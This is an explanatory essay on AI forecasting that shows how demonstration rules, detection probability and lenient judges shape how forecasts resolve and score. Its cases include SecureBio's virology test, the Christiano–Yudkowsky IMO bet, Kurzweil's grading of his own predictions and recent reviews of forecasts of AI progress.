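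For the test in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and ended up with 322, of which 221 include an image.

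To get a human score for comparison, the team gave virologists questions that matched their stated areas of expertise, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the matched questions.

When SecureBio ran older models on the test, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the median expert. Google had released that model in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published the test in April 2025. During that time, an AI system that anyone could use was better than the median virologist at these problems, but no result showed it.

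The February 2024 date is better supported than most claims about latent capability because SecureBio gave the old model the questions. The compiler example in Section 1, by comparison, relied on a guess about what a model would have done if somebody had asked properly. SecureBio could run its test because the model was still available, which is often not true of old AI systems.

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But all of them said they did not use language models in their work, even though they were the people best placed to discover the capability without a test.

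For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Among other questions, it asked them when AI would reach a higher bar on the same test by matching a top team of virologists, which the Institute's summary memo defines as the best of five teams. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. However, o3 already matched the top team when the Institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

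We know that AI passed the median expert by February 2024, but for the top team, we know only that AI had matched it by April 2025. The Institute says AI reached the second result in the months after the survey. This may be right, but the April test sets only the latest possible date, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters were wrong about the near future or about the models they already had.

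They may also have overestimated the virologists. SecureBio was surprised by how badly individual virologists did at finding the answer that a group of experts had agreed on. Someone who assumed that good virologists would score 60% or 70% would expect AI to take years to match them, even with an accurate idea of what the models could do. A forecast of when AI will beat humans depends on both the AI's score and the humans' score, and nobody had measured either before this test existed.

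The error mattered because the Institute had also asked about risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most respondents thought AI would take at least five years to match the team, but it did so within months. An expert who stood by both answers should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

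But the expert could reasonably have revised the 1.5% instead, on the grounds that matching the top team had turned out easier than it sounded. SecureBio says that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, since all the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a trial that tested a separate question, whether good answers help novices do laboratory work.

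### Why missing results are not random

Someone has to pay for a test, and people pay for tests that interest them or bring them money or prestige. The ARC Prize Foundation published Astra's score on its ARC-AGI-3 test on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. The test puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out what to do. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that one run with the standard setup cost $26,000. The foundation offers prizes, and AI companies want a high score on its leaderboard.

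A company would gain much less by announcing in 2026 that its model had passed a school mathematics exam and explored an Atari game. Even hobbyist AI forecasters take little interest in the details. About 1,800 people have forecast when weakly general AI will arrive, but only 62 have answered a Metaculus question about when AI will learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes.

The virology test also had no obvious commercial sponsor. It exists because a group worried about pandemics decided to make it, and developers now use it. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes it in the safety evaluations of Reflection AI's first open-weight model. A similar test for some other laboratory science might or might not have shown the same thing in 2024, but there is no result if nobody has written one.

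The effect on a forecast can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a capability will exist in time, and let *q*, the detection probability, be the chance that somebody publicly demonstrates it before the question closes if it does exist. Under a demonstration rule,

P(question resolves yes) = *p* × *q*.

A forecaster who is 80% sure that AI will be able to do something (*p*), but gives only a 30% chance that anyone will show it if so (*q*), should forecast a 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% chance that it will be shown. Another forecaster who thinks AI probably won't be able to do it (*p* = 25%), but is almost certain that any success would be announced (*q* = 96%), should also forecast 24%, even though the two disagree sharply about what AI will be able to do.

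The same two numbers determine how much to infer when no result appears. If nobody has demonstrated the capability by the closing date, the probability that it exists anyway is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p* was initially 50%. If *q* is 90%, as it might be for a famous problem that several companies are working on, the absence of a result lowers the probability to about 9%. If *q* is 10%, as it might be for an old video game, the probability falls only to 47%. Before April 2025, *q* was close to zero for beating the median virologist on SecureBio's test because the test had not been published, so the lack of a result was almost no evidence.

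These numbers are invented. In practice *q* is hard to estimate, and it varies between tasks in a way that can distort a forecaster's record. If money and attention go to writing, coding and mathematics, AI will tend to reach milestones in those areas early and somebody will report it quickly, so forecasters will look too pessimistic about those areas and too optimistic about neglected tasks. The 2022 survey fits this pattern. Its forecasts were much too late for ChatGPT's five milestones and for publishable theorems, while forecasts for Angry Birds had already proved too early once. But money also improves the technology. The companies that tested their models on mathematics had trained them for it, so some of the difference between mathematics and Angry Birds is a real difference in what AI could do.

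Missing results can also be a bad sign, because people who know a system well are more likely to run a public test when they expect it to succeed. A company that has seen its model get stuck in the second room of Montezuma's Revenge in private tests is unlikely to arrange a public demonstration. If this is common, a capability that hasn't been publicly tested is less likely to exist than one that has, even when the tasks look equally hard to outsiders.

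When someone does test a neglected task, the models may do badly. The research group Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Earthborne Rangers, a card game much less famous than chess or poker. In one version, the researchers gave the models all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of. This helped them complete 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives than they had with their own notes from ten playthroughs. They still completed far fewer than an expert human, who completed 20.

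## What do forecasters dispute when a result is late, partial or graded by its maker?

Even when somebody runs the test, forecasters may disagree about whether the result counts. They argued for years over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and about 8% win gold.

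### The bet

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the IMO would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

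No money was at stake. The winner would get "epistemic credit", which depended on how much more probability that person had given to what happened. If we take the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, the credit is:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky; no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano.

A gold would earn much more credit than four contests without one, because both men thought gold unlikely.

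Yudkowsky and Christiano borrowed the exam conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to AI researchers that also required developers to make their AI open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the forecast true even if the capability existed. He stood by a probability of more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The two were therefore forecasting different events, though they either didn't notice or didn't mind. Yudkowsky was forecasting a latent capability with a December deadline, while Christiano was forecasting what an AI built before a particular contest could do in that contest.

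### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the company's systems together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. The graders were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems.

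The systems were not tested under exam conditions. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. One system, AlphaProof, also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself.

With one more point, the bettors would have had to decide whether a three-day run qualified for a gold medal. Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* set a lower bar but resolved "no" for 2024, even though 28 points is close to the top of the silver range. The question's creator required the AI to be written and trained before the contest, and AlphaProof's extra training would have broken that condition.

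Google DeepMind also announced that AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of the contest, problem 6, which only five students solved. But Christiano had committed in 2022 to a procedure for choosing the "hardest" problem, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results. The procedure picked problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems solved neither of that year's combinatorics problems. So even without the time limit, a technicality would have kept the result from counting against Christiano's 4% forecast.

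### Two gold scores in 2025

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI had not entered the contest and had run its own test of the model on the problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI chose three former IMO medallists to grade each proof, and they had to agree on the score.

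Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model. The IMO's own coordinators had graded the model's solutions by the criteria they used for students. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

In June, Myers had explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that a company has to ask the IMO's organisers to mark its answers if it wants a score comparable with the students', because the mark schemes are not public.

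But official grading covers only the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The public has only the companies' word that their models kept to the time limit.

| Criterion | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
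|---|---|---|---|
| Official entry | No | No | Yes |
| Time limit | No, up to three days | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Independent grading | Yes, by two outside mathematicians | No, by former medallists it chose | Yes, by IMO coordinators |
| Public system | No | No | No |
| Model fixed before the contest | No, training continued | Not independently checked | Not independently checked |

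Google DeepMind had also given its 2025 model a collection of worked solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. Students can study such material beforehand but can't take it into the exam. Whether this matters depends on whether one wants to compare the model with students or find out what the model can do.

### Different questions, different outcomes

The main market on the bet was Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules there. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If a system seemed to benefit from a lot of computing and the company didn't say how long it had run, even when asked, he would assume it had taken too long.

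A company also had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and couldn't make a hundred full-length attempts and report the one that won gold. This last rule does a lot of work. If a system has a 5% chance of gold on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one gold in a hundred is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Outsiders can't easily check that a company has followed such rules. The creator of a rival market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, gave companies a month after the contest to report a result. Traders objected that developers could use the time to adjust their systems to the problems. The creator agreed that this was possible, but thought it would be hard to require proof that a model was final because most companies would never publish theirs. As a compromise, Christiano would give developers the benefit of the doubt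 if they attempted the problems within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign of tampering.

The market on the bet was at 45% at one point before the contest and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the standards of the bet but was "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct, since no model had solved problem 6.

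Questions with other conditions came out differently:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July, because members of the public could not use either company's model.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after both announcements.
- A market on the betting site Polymarket asked whether "any AI" would get a gold medal by the end of 2025, but named the IMO Grand Challenge and another prize as its sources. In the last trades recorded by Struct, a site that tracks such markets, "no" cost 99.9 cents on the dollar.

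Somebody who looked only at the Polymarket price would conclude that no AI had come close.

### Testing a model on a past contest

Months before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold argued about whether they needed to wait for it. AdamK wanted somebody to try OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 problems. AdamK thought the bet should be settled "at least in spirit" if a model won gold within the time limit and OpenAI could confirm that it had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman replied that the terms required a model built before the 2024 contest, which such a model would not have been. Another trader pointed out that a model trained after a contest may have memorised the published solutions. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

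If a model had earned a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems in January 2025, that would have been good evidence about Yudkowsky's version of the bet, provided the problems were new to the model. It would have shown that the capability existed in January, six months before the next contest could show it, but not that any AI could have won gold in July 2024.

Metaculus seems to have accepted this kind of evidence in computer programming. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) was about the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is normally held in the summer. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, the date of an OpenAI paper reporting that the company's o3 model had reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems.

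In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that anyone can download. Willison (2025) reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that it reached a gold-medal score on July's IMO problems. As with the virology test, this shows only that an open model could do it by that date, and one may have been able to earlier.

Two researchers instead tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest. They reported that it could solve five of the six problems when run inside software they had written. If they were right, a public model was already capable of winning a gold medal, but no one had elicited that capability.

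The creator of the market on publicly accessible models rejected this evidence because the researchers had given the model hints. The creator joked that a model was certain to solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. People who already know the answers can steer a model towards them without meaning to. The creator thought an evaluation by the group MathArena was fairer, and it found no public model close to gold.

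The creator proposed a good test. If someone found a prompt that won gold on the 2025 problems, and the same prompt with the same old model also won gold or nearly did on the 2026 problems, the creator would admit the mistake and pay everyone who had bet "yes" twice what they would have won. A prompt written in 2025 could not contain the 2026 solutions, so success would mean that the prompt had brought out an ability the model already had.

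Even without hints, traders would have disagreed about the software. On the Manifold market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, one trader, who admitted to having money at stake, argued that an old model should not count if it needed software written after the contest. The disagreement is again over whether "the system" includes the software around the model.

The choice of problems also affects the date of the first gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If so, with the same models, an equally easy set of problems might have produced a gold earlier, and a harder set might have delayed it. Christiano had worried about this in advance, estimating that an AI able to solve only certain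 kinds of problems would win gold in 10–20% of years.

### Ray Kurzweil marks his own predictions

In the Olympiad case, the man who lost the bet confirmed the result, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s about the technology of 2009. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", for a total of 127, or 86%. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he repeated the 86% and said that 78% were right "exactly to the year". That is the share he had marked as fully correct, so the other 8 percentage points seem to come from predictions he accepted even though they were late.

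Kurzweil's total depends partly on how he divides up the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of his counts, which has only 108 predictions. He marked 89 of these entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a combined 94%.

Independent graders disagreed about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were, but all of their figures were far below 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who recruited volunteers to check the predictions, reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the corresponding figures were 30% and 57%. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put the share that came true at 10–20%.

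Some of the difference comes from things that existed in 2009 but few people used. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would by then be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". The blogger Michael Anissimov listed this as a failed prediction. Kurzweil defended it by pointing to small music players that people wore as pins and to health monitors woven into underwear. These examples show that such devices were possible, but whether they were common depends on how many people had them.

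Another disagreement was about what counts as a single machine. Kurzweil had predicted supercomputers capable of 20 million billion calculations per second. Daniel Lyons of *Newsweek* counted this as wrong because no supercomputer was near that speed in 2009. Kurzweil replied that he considered Google's computers, taken together, to be a supercomputer, and that they were fast enough.

He did not defend every prediction this way. When Fortune asked him for one that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009, although experimental ones already existed.

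### Strict reading or intent

In both cases, people disputed whether the event happened, when it happened and who may judge it, often more than one of these at once. It helps to separate these questions, because settling one doesn't settle the others. The IMO's coordinators can judge whether a proof is correct, but a forecaster must still decide whether a three-day run deserves a medal. If a neutral judge had graded Kurzweil's list, the judge would still have had to decide how widespread something must be to count as happening "commonly".

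The best argument for reading a forecast strictly is that people attach their probabilities to particular words. Christiano gave 8% to the contest version of the bet. He would have given about 10% if companies could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December, and a "much much higher" figure if they could use any past contest at any time. A judge who later adopted one of the looser versions would be scoring him on a forecast he never made. Christiano wrote that "we just weren't predicting the same event". Judges who already know the outcome can also read whatever intent suits them into a forecast, and the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% suggests how much room they have to do so.

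The best argument for reading a forecasting question by its intent is that people write it years in advance, without being able to foresee how the technology will arrive, so the wording only approximates what they want to know. The Grand Challenge's open-source rule made cheating harder, but by 2025 the leading companies were keeping their best models closed. The rule would therefore have produced a "no" despite two gold-medal scores, for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

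Judging the Olympiad bet by what the bettors had meant was fairly safe. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule in 2021, well before he could know it would matter, and Christiano conceded against his own interest. Kurzweil, by contrast, explained what he had meant only after 2009, and his explanations raised his score.

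## How does the resolution rule change a forecaster's score?

A resolution rule affects forecasters differently and can give the better score to the one who understands the technology less well. Simple algebra shows when this happens.

As before, let *p* be the chance that a capability will exist by the deadline, and *q* the chance that somebody publicly demonstrates it in time if it does. The arguments over the Olympiad and Kurzweil's predictions call for a third number. Let *a* be the chance that a generous judge says yes when the capability does not exist. Then

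P(question resolves yes) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If we call this probability *r*, a forecaster who reports *f* has an expected Brier score of

*r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second term penalizes reporting anything other than *r*. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as Metaculus explains in a review of its own AI forecasts. But the score depends on their belief about how the question will resolve, which may differ from what they believe about AI.

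### Counting only what somebody has shown

Take a strict demonstration rule, where *a* = 0 and *r* = *pq*. A forecaster who reports *p*, the true chance that the capability will exist, pays an expected penalty of

(*p* − *pq*)² = *p*²(1 − *q*)².

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, so the question has a 40% chance of resolving yes. One forecaster understands the technology and reports 0.8. Another underrates it and reports 0.3. Their expected scores are:

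| What the question counts | Forecast of 0.8 | Forecast of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration (*r* = 0.4) | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 | 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Existence itself (*r* = 0.8) | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |

Lower scores are better, so the ranking reverses. Under the demonstration rule, the forecaster who is exactly right about the technology does worse than somebody who answers 50% to every question and so always scores 0.25. Even random answers would score 0.33 on average.

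The forecast closer to *r* scores better. The midpoint between 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.55, so the forecaster who said 0.8 falls behind only if *q* is below about 69%.

The penalty also shrinks quickly as *q* rises. With *p* at 0.8, it is 0.16 when *q* is 50%, about 0.026 when *q* is 80%, and less than 0.007 when *q* is 90%. Metaculus found that its users' combined forecast scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, while a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182, an improvement of 0.025. Overlooking a *q* of 80% would therefore worsen the score of a confident forecast by about as much as the weighting improved the combined one.

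A forecaster who knows *q* can avoid the penalty by reporting 0.4. Even then, the expected score is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for correctly reporting a 0.8 chance that the capability exists, because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with an 80% chance. Average Brier scores from two sets of questions with different rules are therefore hard to compare, even if the same person answered both.

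### A judge who says yes too easily

Suppose somebody would certainly demonstrate the capability if it existed (*q* = 1), but the judge has a 30% chance of saying yes when it doesn't exist (*a* = 0.3). If *p* is 0.2, the chance of a yes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Lower scores are better. Under a generous judge, a careful forecaster who reports 0.2 expects to score about 0.30 and a bullish one who reports 0.6 expects about 0.27, so the bullish forecaster narrowly wins. If the judge ruled correctly on whether the capability exists, they would expect 0.16 and 0.32, and the bullish forecaster would clearly lose.

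In general, an accurate forecaster facing such a judge incurs a penalty of *a*²(1 − *p*)². This penalty is largest for capabilities that probably don't exist, unlike the penalty from missed demonstrations, which is largest for those that probably do exist. A judge could be generous by accepting a developer's unsupported statement or by counting a success that depended on hints. Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions suggests that *a* can be substantial, though the volunteers who disagreed with him were judging how common things were as well as whether they existed.

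The effects of missing demonstrations and generous judges can cancel out, but only at one value of *p*, the chance that the capability exists. With *q* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, they cancel when *p* is 50%, so the chance of a yes is also 50%. When *p* is 80%, the chance of a yes is 62%, and when *p* is 20%, it is 38%. Such a rule favours people who keep their forecasts near 50%.

### When the outcome is somebody's opinion

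In Pfau's market, the outcome could be Pfau's own credence rather than yes or no. If a judge settles a question at a credence *c*, the Brier score is (*f* − *c*)², and its expected value is

variance of *c* + (*f* − expected *c*)².

Forecasters get the best expected score by predicting what the judge will decide. Neither *p* nor *q* appears in the formula, so the technology affects the score only through its influence on the judge. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but expects the judge to settle on 0.5 should report 0.5, because reporting 0.8 would add 0.09 to the expected score. Reading the judge's old comments may therefore help a forecaster more than spending the same time testing models.

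This does little harm if the judge is well informed and forecasters expect to end up agreeing, but it means nobody can earn credit for knowing more than the judge. If an AI system could do the task and the judge settles on 0.6, a forecaster who correctly said 1 scores 0.16, while one who guessed the judge's number scores a perfect 0.

Some forecasting questions are resolved by a judge's opinion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise in 2022, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups may have disagreed about AI, or about how readily Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence exists.

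The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In spring 2026 it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such an intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 80%, and expected it around 2050 if it happened. The panelists were predicting a vote by people like themselves. Under a majority rule, a small change of opinion can also reverse the outcome, since 49% agreement means no and 51% means yes. The definition they were given covers only commercially available systems, so a company could have such a system in its laboratory for years without the panel having any reason to vote yes.

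### Why one correction doesn't fit every topic

Adjusting every forecaster's record by a single estimate of *q* can mislead, because *q* can differ between milestones. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching each milestone on a list. Half the milestones are in mathematics, where *q* is 95%, and half are in old video games, where *q* is 25%. The average *q* is 60%.

Under a demonstration rule, about 57% of the mathematics questions and 15% of the game questions will resolve yes. Dividing by the average *q* gives estimates of 95% for mathematics and 25% for games, although the true figure is 60% for both. The correction works for the list as a whole but widens the gap between its halves. Forecasters who specialise in games would still look far too optimistic, and those who specialise in mathematics would now look too pessimistic.

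The chance of a demonstration can also change suddenly within a topic. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that two of them had been solved. Encouraged by this and by how much its internal model had improved, the company set the model to work on all the open problems, and within days it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The model existed before OpenAI heard the rumours, but without them the company might have waited weeks or months to try, and a question with a deadline in early September could have resolved differently.

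### Forecasts of dates

For questions that ask when something will happen, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score. This is the average of the Brier scores a forecaster would get for answering "Will it have happened by this day?" for every day in the question's range. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the score is the gap between that date and the actual date, as a fraction of the range.

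In the compiler story, the model existed in January and the public learned what it could do in October. A demonstration rule gives a perfect score to a forecaster who said October, even though that forecast is nine months late about the technology, and treats a forecast of January as nine months off. If the question covers five years, the January forecaster scores 9/60 = 0.15, where 0 is perfect. Spreading a forecast evenly over the whole range would have scored 0.172 on average on Metaculus' past AI questions, so a forecaster who was right about the technology would do only slightly better than one who had no idea.

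Graders can't correct for the lag by subtracting a fixed number of months, because it was a few weeks at most for the Jacobian counterexample and 14 months for the virology test. Lags also affect questions with a fixed deadline. Suppose demonstrations come at random, with an average wait of a year. A capability that appears three years before the deadline then has a 95% chance of being demonstrated in time, while one that appears a month before has an 8% chance. So even within one topic, *q* is lowest for the capabilities that arrive last.

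### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

People who have reviewed past forecasts disagree about whether forecasters underestimate or overestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its speed every year. He says, for example, that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and he points to an article by Benjamin Todd for more examples. But Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI.

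The article is Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and these are some of its comparisons:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
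| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long an expert would need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

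Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already more bullish than most people's. Some developments came earlier than forecast, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and rated nine false or mostly false because the forecasters had expected too much. One person had predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best result Taylor found was 37.2%. Another had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

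The resolution rule explains little of this disagreement. Waiting for a public demonstration can make an achievement look late or missing, but never early. If AI systems in 2026 had abilities that nobody had shown, the forecasters on Todd's list had underestimated AI by even more than the list suggests. A generous judge could count an achievement too early, but test scores and company revenue leave little room for judgment.

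The score for Alexander's 5% example depends more on the question's wording. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Three months later, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) noted that OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize money. If the question required a solution, a 5% forecast scores 0.9025, close to the worst possible. If it required a prize to be awarded by the end of the year and none is, the same forecast scores 0.0025.

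The rule matters somewhat more for Taylor's list. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that in 2025 AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor marks this "likely false" because there was no strong indication that it was true. But the prediction was about latent capability, and the absence of a disaster is weak evidence against it if nobody capable was trying to cause one. Taylor also rejects the number of lines as a measure of how much code AI writes, and marks as false the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code. If we reversed both grades, seven of the 12 predictions would still be overestimates.

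**The selection of predictions** explains far more. Alexander is writing about people with excellent forecasting records. Taylor collected notable predictions as they came up, and acknowledges that people who make such predictions tend to expect impressive AI. Todd agrees that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. All three could be right about the people they chose.

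The date a forecast names also affects how it can be graded. A forecast for 2054 can be proved too slow before then, but it can't be proved too fast until 2054. A claim that something dramatic will happen in 2025 will have either come true or proved too early by the end of that year. Long-range forecasts that reviewers can already grade will therefore tend to underestimate AI progress, and failed short-range forecasts of breakthroughs will overestimate it, even if everyone's probabilities were reasonable. This may partly explain why Alexander concluded in 2023 that the experts in the 2016 survey had got AI progress "just right", since AI had not yet reached the theorem milestone, which it has since reached decades early.

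The choice of measure can also determine whether a forecast appears too fast or too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI companies automating their own research within about two years. Todd notes that it put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Their first estimate was also higher when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

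In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) considers the *AI 2027* scenario much less accurate. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those the two companies observed. Lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a fair test of *AI 2027*, which was about work inside AI companies, but it is less fair to someone who forecast only a benchmark score, because they weren't predicting how AI would perform in that work.

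Accuracy also varies by topic. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some AI forecasters have done much better on capabilities than on politics and culture. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three bullish forecasters finished in the top tenth of a survey of forecasts for 2025 but still overestimated AI performance on particular tests of programming or AI research.

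Real error is easiest to see when organisers fix the questions and deadlines in advance, as they did for the 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants forecast language models' scores on three tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and reading long texts. They also forecast when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of these four questions, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

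Of the four questions, the resolution rule could matter much only for the Olympiad. AI companies routinely published results on tests like the other three, so *q* was high, and the scores on those tests leave little to a judge's discretion. Without the Olympiad, the averages are about 12% and 30%, so the superforecasters still look badly wrong.

Some errors didn't involve capabilities. Two well-known models of AI timelines, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, start from how fast developers' "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) will grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later review that found both models underestimated this growth. No choice of rule about capabilities would remove that error, because computing power can grow without anyone demonstrating a capability.

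More recent forecasts show the same tendency, though the evidence is less precise. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record on the software-task measure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR, the research group that runs the measure, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd's April date suggests the model could already do this while the panelists were answering. If so, part of their mistake was misjudging what AI could already do, as it may have been with the virology test.

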